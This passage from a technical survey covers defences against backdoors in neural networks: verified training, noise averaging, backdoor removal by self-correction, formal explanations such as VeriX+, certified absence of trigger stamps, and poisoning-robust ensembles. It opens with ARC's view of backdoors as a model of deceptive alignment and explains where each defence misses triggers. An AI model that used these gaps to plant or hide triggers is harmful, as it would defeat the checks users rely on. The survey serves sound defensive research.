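Christiano and colleagues at ARC see the game as an imperfect model of deceptive alignment, because nothing ensures that a defection trigger is random. They are also dissatisfied with defences that rely on relearning, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They hope instead for defences that examine how a model computes its output, as the defence for decision trees does.

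### Verified training and added noise

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk without having to detect a backdoor. In one, the company proves cryptographically that it ran the agreed training algorithm. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because an attacker needs to tamper only with those. The customer can supply them, the company can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them together. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training, and the method is hard to apply when the customer relies on the company's expertise to design the training. The proof also verifies only the training process, so the network may still have natural triggers.

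Another suggestion is to add random noise to the input many times and average the network's outputs. Let h be any network with outputs between −1 and 1, and let h_σ be its average output under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Then

|h_σ(x) − h_σ(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the inputs. The guarantee holds however malicious the network is, although it applies to the averaged output and not to the network itself. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 noisy evaluations estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

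The guarantee is weak for visible stamps. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a white three-by-three square on a black corner changes nine pixels by 1 each, a distance of 3. To guarantee that the square moves the averaged output by at most 0.4, σ would have to be about 29, and noise that strong would make the image unrecognizable. An attacker who knows σ can also choose a larger change.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adds the objection that an attacker who wants a wrong answer on one input can corrupt the network's answers on everything near it. Averaging the answers over that neighbourhood then also gives the wrong answer, while the network's overall accuracy hardly changes.

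### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper therefore proposes to query the network far from the suspicious input. It compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them. The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo some fixed number is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, we pick a random number u and use the program to compute x + u and y − u, then to add the results. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

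A similar method works when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. To predict the answer for x, the defender picks two random points on a line through x, runs the network on them, and fits a straight line to the two outputs to estimate the answer at x. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. Each point, considered alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space, so the attacker cannot corrupt most of the outputs without lowering the network's measured accuracy.

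This method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of features n. Learning the linear function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. However, the method loses precision, because an error of δ/(20n) on most inputs can become an error of δ on x.

For another class of problems, which includes shallow decision trees and functions of a few features, the paper's method builds a new model. It uses the suspect network only to find which patterns matter, then estimates their strengths from clean data. The new model's probability distribution is almost the same whether or not the suspect network had a backdoor.

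These guarantees require only that the network have good average accuracy, which the defender can test. They also require assumptions about the task, such as correct answers that are a nearly linear function of the input and inputs from a known distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such method works for every distribution, and they regard their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice. Even when the method works, the guarantee covers only the cleaned predictions, and the defender never learns whether the original network had a backdoor.

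## Formal explanations computed on trained networks

An attacker builds a cryptographic backdoor to defeat every efficient test, but most trained networks contain no such backdoor. Only experiments can show how much a verifier can prove about those networks. Researchers have computed formal explanations for networks that classify tabular data, digits, clothing, traffic signs and photographs. Which triggers these explanations rule out depends on how many features they leave free and how far those features may change.

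### Free pixels that can take any value

One early method turned the whole network into a logical formula, a step Darwiche calls compilation. This works for small binarised networks, in which every unit outputs one of two values and is therefore a Boolean function of its inputs. If the formula has a suitable form, such as an ordered binary decision diagram, computing the complete reason for a decision takes time proportional to the formula's size. Darwiche's three-pixel explanation for classifying an image as a 0 rules out any trigger in that image's other pixels, whatever their values.

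Ignatiev and colleagues used a constraint solver instead of compilation, which can produce an exponentially large formula. They first tested networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units on 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features. The better of their two types of solver usually needed less than a second per explanation. On average, an explanation contained 60.5% of the features. For one record in a dataset of credit applications, a single feature out of 14 was enough to guarantee the prediction, which excludes every trigger in the other 13. For some other records, the solver could not drop any feature, so the explanation excluded no triggers.

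Classifiers trained on the same data can differ greatly in how much room they leave for a trigger. Every explanation of a Bayesian network classifier's decision on one Republican contained at least nine votes, while four separately trained neural networks gave explanations of three to five votes for the same person.

Images were much harder. For networks with 15 or 20 hidden units that tell two MNIST digits apart, an explanation took 53 seconds to compute on average and contained 64% of the pixels, or about 501 of 784. The other 283 or so could take any value without changing the prediction. The solver never found a smallest explanation within an hour.

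The position of the free pixels depended on the search order. When Ignatiev and colleagues freed pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation ended up in the lower part of the image. They considered this unhelpful to a human reader and got more natural explanations by freeing the pixels far from the centre first. But starting from the top left is a good choice for a tester who suspects a stamp in that corner, because the search tries to free the corner while everything else is still fixed.

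Bassan and Katz also let free pixels take any value, and added a way to tell how close an explanation is to the smallest possible one. Because every explanation shares a pixel with every contrastive set, small contrastive sets give a lower limit:

size of any explanation ≥ number of single pixels that can change the decision + size of the smallest set that touches every pair of other pixels that can change it.

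The verifier can search for single pixels quickly because it has to vary only one pixel at a time. Each pixel it finds is a one-pixel trigger for that image.

Bassan and Katz tested two networks with hidden layers of 30 and 10 units. One classified MNIST digits and the other classified clothing from Fashion-MNIST, whose images are the same size. For each network, they chose the 100 images with the least confident decisions and allowed an hour to search for each image's explanation. All the clothing searches finished, in 141 seconds on average, but only 16% of the digit searches did. The digit explanations were on average at most 1.61 times as large as the smallest possible ones.

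A search that runs out of time still produces a sufficient set, because the pixels it has not yet tested stay fixed. Even the unfinished result therefore guarantees that no pattern confined to the pixels already freed, at any brightness, can change the network's prediction for that image.

Freeing whole patches of neighbouring pixels made the search much faster. It then finished for every digit, in 115 seconds on average, although the explanations could be about five times as large as the smallest ones. The speed can be worth the larger explanations when looking for stamps, because a stamp covers neighbouring pixels and each patch that the verifier frees rules out every stamp inside it.

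### VeriX and VeriX+

Most later studies, including VeriX, let each free pixel change only slightly. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, published in its final form in 2026, describes VeriX+, the successor to VeriX. VeriX+ makes three changes to how the deletion algorithm runs.

The first change is the order in which pixels are tested. For each pixel, VeriX+ computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that pixel varies within its permitted range. It starts with the pixels that have the highest bounds, because freeing them is least likely to change the decision. The original VeriX ignored the permitted range and ranked pixels by how much deleting or inverting each one changed the network's confidence.

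VeriX+ also tests pixels in batches. It tries to free half of them at once, and if the decision could change, it splits the batch and tries again. The pixels stay in the same order, so the explanation is the same as if they were tested one by one. If all the pixels can be freed, two checks are enough. In the worst case, a 784-pixel image takes 1,295 checks instead of 784, but the method is faster in practice because many batches can be freed whole.

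The third change is to the order in which each check tests the alternatives. To prove that a digit's class cannot change, the verifier has to rule out nine other classes. VeriX+ starts with the class that has the network's second-highest score. A check that fails usually fails on this class, and the verifier can then skip the rest.

The table gives averages over the first 100 test images, excluding those for which the empty set was sufficient. The fully connected networks had two hidden layers of ten units. The convolutional networks had two small convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 20 units. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles.

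| Dataset and network | Permitted change per pixel | Pixels in explanation, VeriX | Pixels in explanation, VeriX+ | Seconds, VeriX | Seconds, VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 5% | 187 of 784 | 180 of 784 | 92 | 28 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 5% | 106 of 784 | 101 of 784 | 439 | 42 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 1% | 529 of 1,024 | 334 of 1,024 | 615 | 150 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 1% | 569 of 1,024 | 356 of 1,024 | 1,898 | 251 |
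| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1% | 589 of 1,024 | 466 of 1,024 | 438 | 239 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1% | 665 of 1,024 | 554 of 1,024 | 1,617 | 371 |

On traffic signs, the better order freed about 200 more pixels with the same network and permitted range. A pixel's presence in an explanation is weak evidence that a trigger could use it, because another order might have freed that pixel.

VeriX+ also explained a transformer that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway from pictures taken by a camera on the wing. With a permitted change of 1%, the average explanation had 91 pixels and took a little over six minutes to compute.

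### Abstraction and refinement

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed up the individual check by running it on a smaller network. A proof about one network doesn't generally hold for another, so they construct the smaller network in a way that carries the proof over. To test whether a pixel can be freed, the method goes through these steps:

1. Compute a range for the output of each hidden unit, valid for every input that the test allows.
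2. Remove most of the units. Wherever a removed unit fed into the next layer, add the range of its possible contributions instead.
3. Run the verifier on the smaller network, whose scores are now ranges rather than single numbers. If the lowest possible score of the original class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, free the pixel.
4. Otherwise, take the counterexample that the verifier returns and run the original network on it. If the class changes there too, the pixel stays in the explanation.
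5. If the class does not change, the counterexample came only from the imprecise ranges. Put some of the units back and return to step 3.

In symbols, let the next layer have weights W and biases b, and let the removed units B have outputs in the ranges I_B. The new biases are

b′ = b + W_B · I_B,

where W_B contains the weights on the removed units' outputs. Each entry of b′ is a range.

A small example shows why the method sometimes has to put units back. Suppose a network's decision stays the same as long as the margin 1 + h₁ − h₂ − h₃ is positive. Two free pixels, p and q, can take any value from 0 to 1, and the hidden units compute h₁ = p, h₂ = p and h₃ = q/2. The true margin is 1 − q/2, which is never below 0.5.

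If the method removes all three units, it replaces h₁ and h₂ with the range from 0 to 1 and h₃ with the range from 0 to 0.5. The margin could then be anything from −0.5 to 2, so this range doesn't prove that the decision stays the same. When the method restores h₁ and h₂, they cancel out, and the margin lies between 0.5 and 1. This proves that the decision cannot change, even though h₃ is still missing.

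The proof is valid for the original network because the true output of a removed unit always lies within its range, so the true inputs to each later layer also lie within the ranges computed for that layer. If the original class stays on top under the worst combination of scores, it also stays on top under the true scores. A failed proof on the smaller network is inconclusive for the original one, so the method needs steps 4 and 5. In the worst case, the method puts every unit back. With enough time, the final explanation is the same minimal one that the deletion algorithm would find on the original network in the same order.

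In the experiments, the method started with 10% of the units and added 10% at a time. The MNIST network had seven hidden layers of 200 units and about 400,000 weights. The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks were convolutional. The table compares the standard method, which always uses the full network, with abstraction and refinement. The explanation sizes are those reached within a time limit of 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

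| Dataset | Permitted change per pixel | Average seconds, standard | Average seconds, abstraction | Pixels at time limit, standard | Pixels at time limit, abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 208 | 122 | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 |
| GTSRB | 0.01 | 23,504 | 10,235 | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues also checked the sets of pixels produced by Anchors, which relies on sampling. Even within these tiny ranges, only 25% of its sets were sufficient for MNIST, 17% for GTSRB and 3% for CIFAR-10.

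In the traffic sign images, 93% of the pixels in the formal explanations lay on the sign. The proof covers only changes of up to 0.01 in the background pixels. A yellow sticker next to the sign would change them far more, so the proof does not rule out that such a sticker could affect the decision.

### Which triggers a small range excludes

In the VeriX+ experiments on a fully connected MNIST network, an average explanation contained 180 of the 784 pixels. Each of the remaining 604 or so could change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The explanation therefore excludes every trigger that changes only those remaining pixels and stays within that limit, such as a faint watermark across most of the image.

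The proof does not cover a white three-by-three stamp on a black corner, even if all nine pixels are free. A pixel in an ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels, and the proof covers a rise of at most 12 levels from black. Each of the nine pixels can take 13 values within that limit, so the proof covers about two in every trillion possible patterns for the corner.

The limit applies to each pixel separately, so the proof covers a watermark that changes the 604 pixels by a total of 30, but not the stamp, which changes nine pixels by a total of 9.

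The ranges in the other experiments are narrower still. If the network's inputs run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half brightness levels, and a change of 0.001, the limit for CIFAR-10 in the abstraction experiments, is about a quarter of one level. No other image stored with 256 levels would then be within the 0.001 range, so the explanation would exclude no trigger that an attacker could save in such a file.

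Widening the range makes explanations grow quickly. In a separate test on MNIST, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues found that the average explanation grew from 59 pixels at a range of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012, and the time per image about doubled. These figures give little reason to expect that most of the image would still be free at a range of 1, though they do not show how large an explanation would be.

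Explanations over small ranges can still support a certificate against faint triggers. The VeriX+ experiments included a second MNIST network with the same architecture, whose training also included adversarial examples. For 52.3% of a sample of 300 correctly classified digits, the empty set was sufficient, so no change of up to 0.05 per pixel could alter the decision. By the earlier bound on success rates, any single pattern this faint, even one that covers the whole image, can change the decision on at most 47.7% of the sample. If the sample was random, the limit for all correctly classified digits is about 55%, allowing seven percentage points for sampling error. For the network with ordinary training, the empty set was sufficient for only 4% of the digits, so the limit was 96% even within the sample.

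### Networks that output their own explanations

Bassan, Eliav and Gur used the largest networks in this line of research. They trained a network to output a set of pixels along with each decision, and applied the method to ResNet-50, a network with about 25 million weights, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Producing a set took about a ten-thousandth of a second.

They tested the sets with an adversarial attack that could change the other pixels by up to 0.12. The sets for MNIST contained 1.4% of the pixels on average and withstood the attack on 99.3% of the images. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 13% and 90.4%, and for ImageNet 0.5% and 80.9%. On nearly one in five ImageNet images, the attack changed the decision, which proves that the set was not sufficient. The sets for the other images have not been proven sufficient. The network's accuracy on ImageNet also fell by 4.7 percentage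 points.

In another version, training replaced the pixels outside the set only with black, so a set that passes the test rules out just one pattern. A third version used random values instead, so a rare trigger could go undetected for the same reason as with anchors.

Such sets could still save a verifier a lot of work, because checking one takes a single call instead of one for every pixel. If the call succeeds, the proof is as valid as any other, regardless of who trained the network. But the call may not finish for a network like ResNet-50.

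### The size of the networks

Among these studies, Bassan and Katz used the largest network with proven explanations that let free pixels take any value. It has about 24,000 weights, and most searches on its digits timed out. When free pixels may change only slightly, abstraction and refinement handles networks with hundreds of thousands of weights, and about four million for CIFAR-10, going by the published layer sizes. Large language models can have hundreds of billions. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* states that VeriX+ does not yet scale to such models and attributes this to the difficulty of the underlying problem.

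Computing time also limits how many images a tester can explain, even on networks that are small enough. Explaining one traffic sign takes about 10,000 seconds, so 1,000 signs would take 118 days on one computer. For the small convolutional MNIST network, VeriX+ would take about 12 hours to explain 1,000 digits.

A backdoor could be dangerous even in a small network, such as one that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, where the trigger might be a mark painted on the ground. That network was small enough for VeriX+ to explain its decisions, but the explanations allow each pixel to change by only 1%, so they don't rule out the painted mark as a trigger.

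### Explanation size as a warning sign

VeriX+ explanations tend to be larger when something is wrong with the input. In the experiment that fed photographs and traffic signs to a digit classifier, a random CIFAR-10 photograph had a larger explanation than a random digit about 93% of the time, and a random traffic sign did 98% of the time.

Explanation size can also help to find a network's mistakes. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, an earlier version of the VeriX+ paper, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 500 correctly classified and 500 misclassified images from each of MNIST and GTSRB. A simple classifier that used explanation size and the network's confidence distinguished the two groups with 82% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB, compared with about 50% for guessing.

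Adversarial examples had an even stronger effect on explanation size. For the MNIST network with ordinary training, explanations for correctly classified clean digits averaged 177 pixels. For digits altered by an attack, the average was 466 if the network still classified them correctly and 562 if it did not. An adversarial example often lies close to the boundary between two classes, where small changes to many pixels can alter the decision.

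None of these experiments used a network with a planted backdoor, and many triggered inputs would probably behave differently. If the trigger is perfect, a triggered image has an explanation no larger than the trigger. VeriX+ would likely find a small one, because it first frees the pixels that least influence the predicted class, and the pixels of a strong trigger influence it strongly.

With a permitted change of 5%, the explanation could even be empty, as in the four-feature example, because a white stamp would probably stay bright enough to activate the backdoor. An alarm for large explanations would then not distinguish the triggered image from an especially clear digit.

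A backdoor based on digital signatures could have the opposite effect, since almost every feature may belong to the explanation of a triggered input. A tester who does not know the type of backdoor would have to look for both unusually large and unusually small explanations. But small explanations are also common among clean images. For the network trained on adversarial examples, more than half of the correctly classified digits had empty explanations, which would all set off an alarm for small explanations.

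## Experiments that verify the absence of a trigger

A tester can rule out a stamp by letting the pixels under it vary and proving that no pattern there produces the target class, without fully explaining any image. Pham and Sun built a verifier around this idea and describe it as the first method to formally verify that a network is safe from backdoor attacks. Unlike VeriX+, it lets each of these pixels take any value from black to white. It also looks for a single pattern that works on many images.

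### Checking one batch of images

The basic check takes a batch of images, a stamp size and a target class. For each position where the stamp fits, it goes through these steps:

1. Let every pixel under the stamp take any value from 0 to 1, and fix the other pixels of each image at their own values.
2. For each image, compute lower and upper bounds on the output of every unit in the network.
3. Use the bounds to write down the conditions that the stamp must meet for the target class to get the highest score on that image.
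4. Combine the conditions for all the images, with the same variables for the stamp's pixels throughout, and run a constraint solver to look for a stamp that meets them all.

If the solver proves that no stamp meets all the conditions, the position is clear. The batch is safe if every position is clear.

Suppose the stamp is a single pixel with brightness p. The conditions might be p > 0.7 for one image and p < 0.4 for another. A stamp may work on either image alone, but none works on both, so the batch is safe.

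The bounds come from DeepPoly, an existing method that bounds each unit's output with linear expressions in the previous layer's outputs. These bounds include every output the unit can produce and usually some it can't. A proof that the conditions conflict is therefore valid for the real network, but a stamp that meets them all may still fail. If it does, the verification method adjusts the stamp's pixels to close the gap between the target class's score and the highest score of any other class, summed over the batch. If this doesn't produce a working stamp, the position remains undecided.

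### How the check relates to sufficient sets

For a single image, the check is close to the earlier test for a safe region. If the conditions for that image have no solution, no pattern under the stamp can produce the target class. This is slightly weaker than sufficiency, because a pattern there might still produce a different wrong class. If the conditions have no solution for any wrong class, the pixels outside the stamp are a sufficient set.

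One such image rules out a working stamp at that position for the whole batch, since the stamp would have to work on every image. Pham and Sun's program therefore first checks the images one at a time and moves on to the next position as soon as one image rules out the target class. When this happens at every position, the certificate for the batch consists only of proofs about single images.

Requiring one shared pattern helps at positions where every image has some stamp that works on it. For the earlier classifier that compares two corners of an image, every rejected image has such a stamp in the top-left corner. But two rejected images with different bottom-right corners need different stamps, so no single stamp there works on a batch that contains both.

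A proof that relies on the shared pattern covers fewer triggers than a proof from a single image. Pham and Sun suggest that a tester who suspects a trigger of another shape can check a square large enough to cover it. This is valid wherever a single image clears the position, because that proof covers everything the square could contain, but it can fail elsewhere. Suppose a network outputs the target class when pixel s is white and its neighbour u matches a distant pixel v. In one image u and v are both black, and in another they are both white. Turning s white produces the target class on both images, but a two-pixel stamp that also sets u does so on only one. The check would correctly find no two-pixel stamp that works on both images, even though a one-pixel trigger exists. The problem does not arise if the extra pixels are the same in every image, as they are in the black corners of most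 digit images.

### From safe batches to a success rate

A safe batch excludes only triggers that work on every image in it. To exclude less reliable triggers, Pham and Sun check many random batches. If a trigger has success rate θ, it works on all K images of a random batch with probability θ^K. The share of safe batches can then be at most

1 − θ^K.

A trigger with a given success rate limits the share of batches that can be safe. If the true share is above that limit, no such trigger exists. For example, a trigger that works 90% of the time fools all five images in a batch 59% of the time, because 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. At most 41% of batches can then be safe, so a share clearly above 41% rules out that trigger.

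The table gives the thresholds for several settings. The last column gives the number of batches the test needs if every batch is safe, calculated with the error settings from Pham and Sun's worked example.

| Success rate to exclude | Images per batch | Chance that the trigger fools the whole batch | Share of safe batches must exceed | Fewest batches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 59% | 41% | 95 |
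| 90% | 10 | 35% | 65% | 150 |
| 80% | 5 | 33% | 67% | 155 |
| 80% | 10 | 11% | 89% | 206 |
| 50% | 5 | 3% | 97% | 223 |

With one image per batch, the share of safe images must exceed 1 − θ. This is the earlier bound of 1 − q on the success rate, applied to all positions at once. Larger batches can improve on that bound because all the images must share one pattern.

A sequential test determines the number of batches. After each batch, it compares the hypothesis that the share of safe batches is one percentage point above the threshold with the hypothesis that it is one percentage point below. The test stops when the results so far are at least 99 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Undecided batches count as not safe.

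The worked example uses a network with three hidden layers of ten ReLU units. The aim is to exclude triggers with a 90% success rate, using batches of five. For target class 0, the test stopped after 95 batches, which is possible only if all of them were safe. For target class 2, it stopped after 188 batches, of which 133 were safe and 55 were not, according to the test's formula. The safe share of 71% was still far enough above 41% for a certificate.

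Each safe batch has a logical proof, but the success rate is inferred statistically from the batches. The settings allow a false certificate about 1% of the time. Because of the one-point margin below the threshold, this error rate applies only to triggers that work at least 90.3% of the time. For a 50% success rate and batches of five, the same margin raises that minimum to about 53%.

### Results on digit networks

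Pham and Sun tested 51 networks trained on untampered MNIST data. Of these, 45 were small, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 units each. A third of the small networks used ReLU units, and the rest used a smooth activation, either sigmoid or tanh. The remaining six networks were larger, including three convolutional networks and one network with three layers of 1,024 units (about 2.9 million weights).

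The first experiment ran the basic check for three-by-three stamps on a single batch, the first 100 test images. It left out images that the network misclassified or already put in the target class. Each network had ten target classes, which made 510 tasks in total, and the method proved the batch safe in 455 of them, or 89%. It succeeded on all 60 tasks for the six larger networks. It did worse on tanh networks than on the others, probably because DeepPoly's bounds are looser for tanh units.

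These 455 proofs rule out only stamps that work on every image in the batch, which has about 90 images after the exclusions. A trigger with a 99% success rate would fail on at least one of 90 random images about 60% of the time, so the batch could be safe even if the network had such a trigger.

The second experiment applied the statistical test to six of the small networks. The time limit per task was two hours for networks with three hidden layers and ten hours for those with five. The table gives the average time in minutes per target class.

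| Network | 90%, batches of 5 | 90%, batches of 10 | 80%, batches of 5 | 80%, batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3 layers of 10 | 32 | 47 | 56 | 69 |
| ReLU, 5 layers of 50 | 342 | 494 | 552 | 600 |
| Sigmoid, 3 layers of 10 | 47 | 59 | 93 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 50 | 477 | 588 | 600 | 600 |
| Tanh, 3 layers of 10 | 114 | 105 | 51 | 26 |
| Tanh, 5 layers of 50 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

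The best results came from excluding triggers with a 90% success rate using batches of five, where the four ReLU and sigmoid networks received certificates for 39 of their 40 target classes. Lowering the success rate to 80% caused many more timeouts. The larger sigmoid network at 80% and the larger tanh network in every setting averaged 600 minutes, which means that all ten tasks reached the time limit and produced no certificate.

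Certification usually took longer with larger batches, because the test then needs more batches. The smaller sigmoid network was an exception at 80%, where more of its tasks succeeded with ten images per batch than with five. Pham and Sun attribute this to fewer undecided batches.

The experiments did not test for triggers with a success rate of 50%, which would still be useful to many attackers. At a 90% success rate, the larger ReLU network, with about 50,000 weights, needed at least 95 batches and almost six hours per target class. At the same pace, the 223 batches needed to rule out a trigger with a 50% success rate would take about 13 hours per target class, even if every batch were safe.

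For the smaller tanh network, the method found triggers for target classes 2 and 5 with success rates of at least 80%. Nobody had planted a backdoor in this network, so these are natural triggers. Refusing a certificate was still correct, because the certificate concerns the network's behavior, regardless of whether anyone tampered with it.

Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks on data in which a fifth of the images had a white three-by-three square in one corner. The attack reached a success rate of 80% on 33 of the networks. For each of those 33, the method recovered the exact white square, in 50 seconds on average. However, the experiment used only images on which the planted square worked, and a tester who does not know the trigger cannot select such images.

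### Triggers outside the certificate

Certificates for three-by-three stamps do not cover larger ones. The same method can check larger stamps, but letting more pixels vary loosens the bounds, and Pham and Sun warn that the result may be inconclusive. Scattered triggers are a bigger problem, because the method checks one position at a time and there are far too many possible sets of nine pixels to check each one.

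The certificate can also miss a trigger that works only on images from one class, because the trigger's success rate over all images would be low. For example, a face recognition system might identify Bob as a manager when he wears the trigger but treat everyone else normally. Pham and Sun's solution is to run the test only on images from the class in question. For a digit classifier, a tester who does not know which class the attacker chose must then check 90 pairs of original and target classes instead of ten targets.

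The method cannot handle most triggers that depend on the image. But it should handle a fixed pattern blended into each image at a known strength, because the pixels are still a linear function of the pattern. A trigger that imitates a reflection in a window is much harder to express as constraints and may cover the whole image. A digital signature is different for every input, so it also falls outside the definition of a shared stamp.

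A certificate covering every possible input would be harder to compute than one covering a test set. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) considers a ReLU network and a fixed patch whose pixels take values from a finite list. Deciding whether some pattern in the patch produces the target class on every input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the other features can take any real value, as it is with yes-or-no features. Under the usual assumptions about complexity classes, no method can settle this question in general with a polynomial number of ordinary verifier calls.

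Wurm treats this result as a lower bound on the difficulty of Pham and Sun's problem and concludes that their search over possible triggers is unavoidable. But a trigger in Wurm's problem has to work on every input. Pham and Sun check finite batches, and ruling out a trigger for a finite batch is only a coNP problem.

Wurm also shows that allowing intermediate pixel values can create triggers that no attacker can use if the real system accepts only black and white pixels. Suppose one part of a network responds when a pixel is brighter than 0.5 and another responds when it is darker. At exactly 0.5 neither responds, which may force the target class even though black and white do not. Pham and Sun's proofs of absence are unaffected, because a proof for all values from 0 to 1 also covers black and white.

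Proofs for very large models are still an open problem. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, calls them a grand challenge and suggests dividing a network into blocks, verifying each block and combining the guarantees. Even partial coverage could block many triggers spread across a network.

### Small changes shared by all images

Related verifiers exclude universal perturbations. The shared change δ may cover the whole image, but no pixel can change by more than ε.

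*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* starts with the margin by which an image's correct class beats each wrong class. For every margin, the method computes a lower bound of the form

margin ≥ a · δ + b,

where the numbers in a and b depend on the image and the wrong class. A solver then finds the shared change δ that leaves the fewest images with only positive bounds. The network certainly classifies at least that many images correctly, whatever shared change the attacker chooses. The number of yes-or-no variables in this search depends on how many images and classes there are, but not on the size of the network.

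A small example shows why sharing δ matters. Suppose one pixel may change by δ, which is at most 0.1 in either direction, and the margins of two images are at least 0.05 + δ and 0.05 − δ. Considered separately, either bound can fall to −0.05, so neither image can be proved robust on its own. But the two bounds always add up to 0.1, so at least one is positive, and no shared change can make the network misclassify both images.

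*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* presents RACoon, a verifier that also uses the shared change when it computes the bounds. For a ReLU unit with input x, the line αx is a valid lower bound for any slope α from 0 to 1, and the slope determines how tight the final bounds are. Earlier methods chose the slopes for each image separately, but RACoon chooses them jointly for several images to prove that no single change fools them all. Compared with the best earlier method, it improved the guaranteed accuracy by up to 16.5% on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10. It took less than eight seconds for 20 MNIST images, even on the larger convolutional networks, but it does not scale to networks trained on ImageNet.

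RACoon's experiments used batches of 20 MNIST images or ten CIFAR-10 images, and a guarantee for so few is weak evidence about the rest. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* proves how much to subtract from the accuracy guaranteed on a sample to get a guarantee for all images from the same source. The proof works because the worst change for all images does not depend on which ones the tester samples. The accuracy guaranteed on the sample holds under every permitted change, including this one, so the subtraction only has to cover the sampling error for a single change. At 95% confidence, the subtraction is about 32 percentage points for 20 images, 13 for 100 and 4 for 1,000.

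A universal perturbation can be a faint watermark over the whole image, which is too large to be one of Pham and Sun's small stamps. But some of RACoon's MNIST tests let each pixel change by at most 0.1 or 0.12, which is far too little to produce a white stamp on a black corner.

### Counting the inputs on which a trigger works

When a tester already has a suspected trigger, the remaining question is how often it works. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, answer it by counting. Their tool, NPAQ, handles binarised networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. For a trigger that sets the pixels in M to the values t, it counts the inputs x that satisfy

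x_j = t_j for every j in M, and f(x) = c.

Dividing by the number of inputs that contain the trigger gives its success rate over all possible inputs.

Exact counting is too slow, so NPAQ translates the network into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. It divides the solutions at random into groups of roughly equal size, counts one group with a SAT solver and scales up the result. The estimate is within a chosen factor of the true count, with a chosen level of confidence. The experiments covered 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, and NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each.

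Baluta and colleagues found that a trigger's success rate on test images can differ considerably from its rate over all possible inputs. Most possible inputs look like noise, so the rate on test images is usually the better estimate of how often the trigger would work on real photographs.

An estimated count cannot prove that a trigger is perfect, because a slightly lower success rate could give the same estimate. If a trigger works often, adding it to random inputs and running the network would also estimate its success rate well. Counting is most useful for behaviour that is too rare for random samples to find, but it does not search for unknown triggers. Covering every three-by-three black-and-white stamp in every position on an MNIST image would take 346,112 counts for each target class.

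### Guarantees about the training data

Certified training defences address an attacker who alters part of the training data and later adds a trigger to an input. They guarantee that the attack does not change the prediction, as long as the attacker alters only a limited number of training examples and the changes to the input are also limited.

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) divides the training data into separate parts and trains one network on each. Adding or deleting a training example affects only one part, so it can change at most one network. For a new input, a verifier tries to prove for each network that no permitted trigger could change its prediction. If the verifier fails, that network abstains. PECAN predicts the class with the most votes, including the votes of abstaining networks.

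Let N₁ be the number of networks with proven votes for the winning class, N₂ the number with proven votes for the runner-up, and N₃ the number that abstain. The prediction is guaranteed to survive r additions or deletions if

r ≤ (N₁ − N₂ − N₃) / 2,

apart from a small correction for ties. In the worst case, all the abstaining networks vote for the runner-up, and every poisoned example moves one more vote from the winner to the runner-up. With 70 proven votes for the winner, 10 for the runner-up and 20 abstentions, the guarantee covers 20 additions or deletions. Replacing an example counts as one of each, so the attacker could replace ten examples without changing the prediction.

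A proof that a network's prediction for an input withstands any change to s features also shows that every set leaving out only s features is sufficient for that input. In the main comparison with an earlier defence, Zhang and colleagues allowed a trigger of just one feature. To match that defence's accuracy on MNIST, they divided the 60,000 training images among 3,000 networks, or about 20 images each.

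In tests with actual attacks, PECAN reduced the average success rate of image-patch attacks from 90.24% to 0.67%, and that of an attack on malware detection from 66.37% to 2.19%. These figures count an attack as successful only if PECAN certified the prediction.

Another approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the data and combines the predictions of many models to give probabilistic guarantees. Zhang and colleagues note that it typically requires retraining thousands of models to certify a single input, although these can be reused for a limited number of other inputs. Pham and Sun note that an early version could handle only two-pixel triggers on a toy network with two layers and two classes. *Cert-SSB* (2025) reports that smoothing has since worked on datasets as large as ImageNet, where deterministic methods struggle.

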